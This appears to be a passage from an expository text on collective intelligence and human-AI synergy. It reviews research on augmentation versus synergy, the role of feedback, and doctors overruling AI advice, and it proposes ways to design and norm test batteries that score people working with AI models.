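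Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. In the first study, the average correlation between tasks was 0.28. The first principal component accounted for 43% of the variation, but this largely restates the average correlation. More importantly, a group's score on this collective factor correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played draughts against a computer, a task outside the battery.

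Across both studies, the collective factor correlated surprisingly weakly with the members' own intelligence, at 0.15 with their average and 0.19 with that of the brightest member. It correlated at 0.26 with their average score on a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups also did better when members took more equal turns speaking.

Later studies disagree about this. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with over 5,000 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a collective factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. But in 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Also in 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed earlier data and concluded that the evidence for a single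 factor was weak.

Averaging may explain part of the weak link with intelligence. The average IQ of three randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, compared with 15 for individuals, so groups differ less in average ability than individuals do. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Bates and Gupta's groups had the same limitation. A collective factor is more convincing when it predicts an outside task, as Woolley's did, and when researchers measured each member's ability well.

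### Augmentation and synergy

A person and an AI system working together show augmentation if they perform better than the person alone, and synergy if they perform better than whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why the difference matters. People from the same pool used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI system that was right 73% of the time.

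| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The AI system helped people on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, though, it would have done better without them.

To measure augmentation, researchers need to test people working alone and people working with the AI system. To measure synergy, they also need to test the AI system alone, on the same items and with the same scoring. Augmentation is the more useful measure if the law requires a person to make the decision. A company that is free to automate the task needs to know whether there is synergy.

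Group averages can also create the appearance of synergy. Suppose half of a firm's employees score 90% alone and the other half score 50%, while the AI system scores 75%. If the employees average 80% with the system, they beat both their average of 70% alone and the system's 75%. Yet the firm could get 82.5% by letting the strong employees work alone and giving the weak employees' work to the system. Researchers should therefore report each person's results as well as the average.

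### What 106 experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and found 74 that reported all three results. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and provided 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. To combine different kinds of score, the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Together against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
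| Together against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – on decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – on creating something, such as text or images | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation of 0.64 standard deviations means that the average person with AI scores higher than 74% of people without it. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

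The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine parts that people can leave to AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI system each made the whole decision. Only three experiments divided the work into parts beforehand, too few to show whether doing so helps.

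Where people alone outperformed the AI system, synergy and augmentation are the same comparison, so the gain of 0.46 means that even a weaker AI system helped people. A person made the final decision in over 95% of the combinations, and Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI system. As AI systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, which is the situation where the older experiments found losses. Those losses may differ in size with today's models, which allow a much longer exchange than a single piece of advice.

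The synergy results also vary greatly between experiments. Sampling error accounts for only about 2% of this variation, so the average, −0.23, is a poor forecast for any particular workplace.

A referee raises a different objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. People often supervise AI systems to prevent rare disasters, and average performance doesn't show whether they succeed. Suppose an AI system alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, five of them disastrous, while a supervised system makes 30 mistakes, one of them disastrous. Supervision lowers accuracy from 98% to 97%. But if a disaster does as much harm as 20 ordinary mistakes, supervision cuts the total harm from the equivalent of 115 ordinary mistakes to 49. To measure this benefit, researchers have to weight errors by the harm they do and include enough dangerous cases.

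### Whether people had a chance to learn

A person can't learn when to trust an AI system without finding out when it was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same 74 papers to see whether participants had a chance to learn this. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were correct. Only ten of the papers included any conditions with feedback.

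Synergy averaged 0.12 standard deviations with feedback and −0.17 without it, but both intervals include zero. The evidence that feedback made a difference was weak overall, but stronger in studies where the AI system explained its advice. In those studies, synergy averaged 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that an explanation can make wrong advice persuasive, and feedback lets people discover that the advice was wrong.

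However, only 24 of the 370 comparisons combined explanations with feedback. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that provided it may have had easier tasks or better AI systems. The researchers checked other study characteristics one at a time and found effects in the same direction, but they accept that only an experiment can show that feedback causes synergy.

Feedback changes what a test measures. A 30-trial test without feedback shows how people handle an unfamiliar AI system, whereas the last ten trials of a longer test with feedback show how well they have learnt to use it. An employer will usually care more about the second result.

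### Where the gain comes from

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out exactly when synergy occurs for right-or-wrong decisions. They consider a person who answers alone, sees the AI system's answer and then makes a final decision. If the person never abandons an answer that both gave, the final decision can differ only where they disagree:

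gain over the AI = share of cases where the person rightly overrules it − share where the person wrongly overrules it

gain over the person = share of cases where the person rightly gives way − share where the person wrongly gives way

Synergy requires both gains to be positive. If people sometimes abandon a shared answer, both formulas need the same correction, which adds the cases where this turned a wrong answer into a right one and subtracts those where it did the opposite. The result follows from counting cases, so it holds for any AI system, but it doesn't explain why people overrule good advice.

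Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven studies of doctors. The last two columns are counts of decisions in which a doctor kept an answer that differed from the AI system's.

| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Rightly overruled | Wrongly overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
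| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

Only the last three studies show synergy, and in all three the doctors were at least slightly better than the AI system, which fits the meta-analysis. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap". They think a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it.

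In those four studies, the main problem was instead that doctors ignored good advice. Doctors who had been wrong at first accepted correct advice only 16% to 41% of the time, while those who had been right rejected wrong advice 85% to 91% of the time. Training them to be more sceptical of the AI system would probably have made their results worse.

The large gain on the X-rays comes from only 12 images. Seven doctors judging 12 images would make 84 decisions, but the counts add up to 288, so either each image required several decisions or one of the figures is wrong. Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems, which may make different mistakes from real ones.

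When people answer before they see the AI system's advice, their final decision is also a second look at the case, so they may improve even if the advice doesn't help. On the colorectal lesions, doctors made the right final decision 245 times after both they and the AI system had been wrong. A comparison group that takes a second look without AI would show how much of the gain comes from thinking again.

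### An ability to work with AI

If some people are consistently better than others at working with AI, a test could measure this as an ability. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, applied item response theory (IRT) to data from 667 people who had answered reasoning questions with and without an AI model. A simplified version of their approach uses two formulas for the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

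alone: log odds = *θ* − *b*

with AI: log odds = *κ* + *m* − *b*

As in ordinary IRT, *b* is the question's difficulty and *θ* is the person's solo ability. The person's ability with AI is *κ* (kappa), and *m* is the boost that a particular AI model gives the average person. The analysis estimates all these values together, with the averages of *θ* and *κ* set to zero. Each person's solo answers determine *θ*, their answers with AI determine *κ*, and comparing people who used different AI models gives *m* for each model.

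Suppose Carla has a *θ* of 1 and a *κ* of 0.5, while David has a *θ* of −1 and a *κ* of 0. They use an AI model with an *m* of 1.5 on a question with a difficulty of 0.5. Carla's chance of success rises from 62% to 82%, and David's from 18% to 73%. Riedl and Weidmann found the same pattern in their data, where people with high ability did best overall but people with low ability gained most.

OpenAI's GPT-4o raised people's performance by 29 percentage points, and Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 23. GPT-4o's advantage was smaller when people used the models than when the models worked alone, so a benchmark of the models alone would exaggerate how much a user gains by switching to the stronger one. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but under the definitions used here they are augmentation, because they compare people with AI to people without it.

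*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) argues that the data also contain evidence of something beyond delegation. People improved by an estimated 0.80 even on questions that the AI model couldn't solve alone. If this is in log odds, as is usual in IRT, it roughly doubles the odds of a right answer.

This doesn't establish synergy over the whole test. Suppose an AI model alone solves 80 out of 100 questions. A person using it solves eight of the other 20, but makes mistakes on ten of the 80 the model solved. Together they score 78, so the person would have done better to copy the model's answers. A model that failed a question once may also succeed when someone rewords it or asks again, so the model may have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" questions.

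### Whether it is really a separate ability

Riedl and Rosas report that a model with separate *θ* and *κ* predicted answers much better than a model with only one ability. The advantage was 50.9 on a measure of predictive accuracy, with a standard error of 10.2, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But this shows only that the two abilities aren't identical. With enough data, researchers can distinguish abilities that rank people in almost the same order. An employer needs to know how strongly *θ* and *κ* correlate, because if the correlation is very high, an ordinary reasoning test would pick nearly the same people.

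Riedl and Rosas report a correlation of 0.80 between people's gains from AI on questions the model could solve alone and their gains on questions it couldn't. People who benefited on one set usually benefited on the other too. If they had only copied the model's answers, they would have gained only on the questions it could solve.

People with a stronger theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or thinks, tended to do better when working with AI but not when working alone. A user with this ability might notice that the AI model lacks a fact and supply it. The quality of the model's replies also varied with moment-to-moment changes in a person's perspective-taking. *κ* may therefore depend partly on how carefully someone is working at the time.

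Riedl and Rosas go further and report no benefit from AI for people with a theory-of-mind score of zero. The estimate is −0.07, with an interval from −0.84 to 0.70, which is compatible with either a large benefit or considerable harm. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence* (2026) also links success with AI to perspective-taking, curiosity and intellectual humility rather than to raw cognitive ability. The four-page paper describes its results as preliminary, and a replication is in preparation.

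These findings resemble Woolley's result about reading emotions from eyes. This is encouraging, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Riedl has worked on both groups and AI. The dispute with Bates and Gupta is a reason to measure solo ability thoroughly before concluding that it hardly matters.

Nobody yet knows whether *κ* is stable enough to record in a personnel file. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and current models can do much more without guidance. If a newer model prompts the user for missing facts, a user who is good at anticipating which facts it needs may lose much of their advantage. A different skill, such as finding a subtle mistake in a long and convincing answer, may become more important.

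The existing data can't separate a general ability to work with AI from a talent for working with one model, because that would require the same people to work with several models. Working with AI on reasoning questions may also take different skills from working with it on a week of programming. Researchers could test whether *κ* is stable by having several hundred people work with three models on two kinds of task, then repeating the test six months later. High correlations across all conditions would justify treating *κ* as a trait.

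### From test questions to real work

Gains on short questions may not carry over to practical work. In a randomized trial published in 2026, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices a series of biology laboratory tasks. One group could use the internet and AI models from mid-2025, while the other could use only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core series, compared with about five in the other group (6.6%).

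Results on individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4. But the interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial can't rule out a modest loss or a large gain. The models couldn't do the physical work alone, so their solo score was effectively zero, which means synergy would be the same as augmentation.

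The trial is consistent with the 29-point gain on reasoning questions. An AI model can supply the answer to a question, but a novice in a laboratory also has to carry out each step by hand and notice when something has gone wrong. A test of human-AI pairs that uses only written questions wouldn't measure those skills.

A study of software projects shows how much the result depends on the outcome researchers choose. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, Hao He and colleagues compared open-source projects that had adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that hadn't. The amount of new code rose sharply at first, but the gain faded within a few months. Warnings from code-checking software rose by about 30%, and the code became about 40% more complex. Both increases lasted and slowed later work.

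Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang tracked AI's effect from programming activity to finished products. According to a summary MIT Sloan published in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. A company that counted lines of code could conclude that AI had nearly tripled its output, while its customers might notice little change.

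These two studies followed real projects instead of assigning tools at random, so the projects that adopted AI may have differed in other ways. Software teams also need time to review and test code, and faster coding doesn't shorten that work. The results are still a good reason to judge a test of human-AI pairs by how well it predicts finished work that others accept, rather than the amount produced.

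### Designing a battery for pairs

A test maker first has to decide whether to measure the person, the AI model, or the two together. An employer choosing between applicants should have them all use the same model. A developer choosing between two versions of a model should have similar groups of people try each one. A hospital that wants to know how well its current doctors and software work together can test that combination.

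The first two uses assume that people and AI models contribute separately to the score. Suppose Carla scores 80 with one model and 75 with another, while David scores 70 and 85. Carla is better with the first model and David with the second, so neither is better at working with AI in general. Test makers can use generalizability theory to estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from the person, the model and the match between them. If most of it comes from the match, only a score for each combination of person and model makes sense.

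The rules also have to specify the tools. Applicants who take the test with the same model, settings, time limit and internet access can be compared fairly, but an applicant who has spent months setting up other tools may do much better at work than on the test. The battery could include one part with standard tools and another with the applicant's own, with a separate score for each. ARC Prize does something similar when it reports a model's results under two harnesses.

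Separating the person's contribution from the system's takes several conditions, with different but equally difficult questions in each:

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Person alone | Solo ability, and the baseline for augmentation |
| Person alone, with a second look | How much people gain by thinking again |
| AI alone, given the question as written | What anyone could get by copying and pasting |
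| Person with the standard AI | Ability to work with that AI |
| Person with their own tools | Likely performance at work |

It is tempting to subtract the first score from the fourth and call the result the person's skill with AI. But the difference contains the errors of both scores. If the two tests are equally spread out, its reliability is:

(average reliability of the two tests − their correlation) / (1 − their correlation)

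If two tests each have a reliability of 0.85 and correlate at 0.70, the difference between their scores has a reliability of only 0.50. The difference between a person's scores with and without AI also favours people who do badly alone, because they have more room to improve. An employer who wants the best results should look at the score with AI, and use the difference only to compare large groups.

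The choice of questions matters just as much. If an AI model alone solves 95% of them, everyone who pastes them in will get about 95%, and the test will hardly separate people. Better questions would require facts that only the person has, or lead the model into a plausible mistake. *HAI-Eval* (Luo et al., 2025) presents a coding benchmark for measuring what people and AI achieve together. Such a benchmark can include tasks that neither partner is likely to solve alone. These tasks leave plenty of room for synergy, but because they are chosen for that reason, the results can't show how common synergy is in ordinary programming.

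One subtest could measure how well people use advice. The examinee would answer questions, see advice that is sometimes wrong, and then give final answers. The battery should report separately how often the examinee accepts correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice, because someone who accepts everything would get a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The doctors in the four studies without synergy would have scored well on rejecting wrong advice and poorly on accepting correct advice, so their hospitals would have known to train them on the second skill.

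Another subtest could ask people to predict how well their AI partner will do. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate both their own score and a partner's. Without feedback, people expected an AI partner to get three more questions right per set than themselves, but a human partner to get only 0.8 more. With feedback, they adjusted their estimates mostly within the first four to six sets. Even after that, they expected strong AI partners to get about 0.6 more questions right than equally good human partners. The subtest would therefore need at least six rounds of feedback before scoring began.

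The conversations could supply further evidence. Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, used software agents to model what team members have in mind as they communicate. A similar program might detect whether an examinee gives the AI model the facts it needs. But test makers would have to check that the program rewards useful messages rather than long or polite ones.

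Norms are the hardest part to maintain, because a new AI model can suddenly raise everyone's score. If the battery's makers change the model without updating the norms, an average applicant will look outstanding. If they keep the old model, the test will gradually stop resembling the work, and they will depend on the developer to keep that model available unless it is an open model they can store and run themselves.

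The makers can use linking to update the norms. They could have 200 people take one form of the test with the old model and an equivalent form with the new one, with half the people using the old model first and half the new. If the new model raises everyone's log odds by about the same amount, the makers can adjust the old norms by that amount. If it helps some people much more than others, a single adjustment won't work.

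The correlation between the two sets of scores shows which is the case. If it is 0.60 and both tests have a reliability of 0.80, the correlation without measurement error would be 0.75. Many people would then change places in the ranking, and the test makers would need to test a new norm group. Repeating such studies every year would cost far more than producing a new edition of an ordinary battery every decade or so. It would be cheaper to keep long-term norms only for the solo tests and to label each score earned with AI with an expiry date and the name of the model used.
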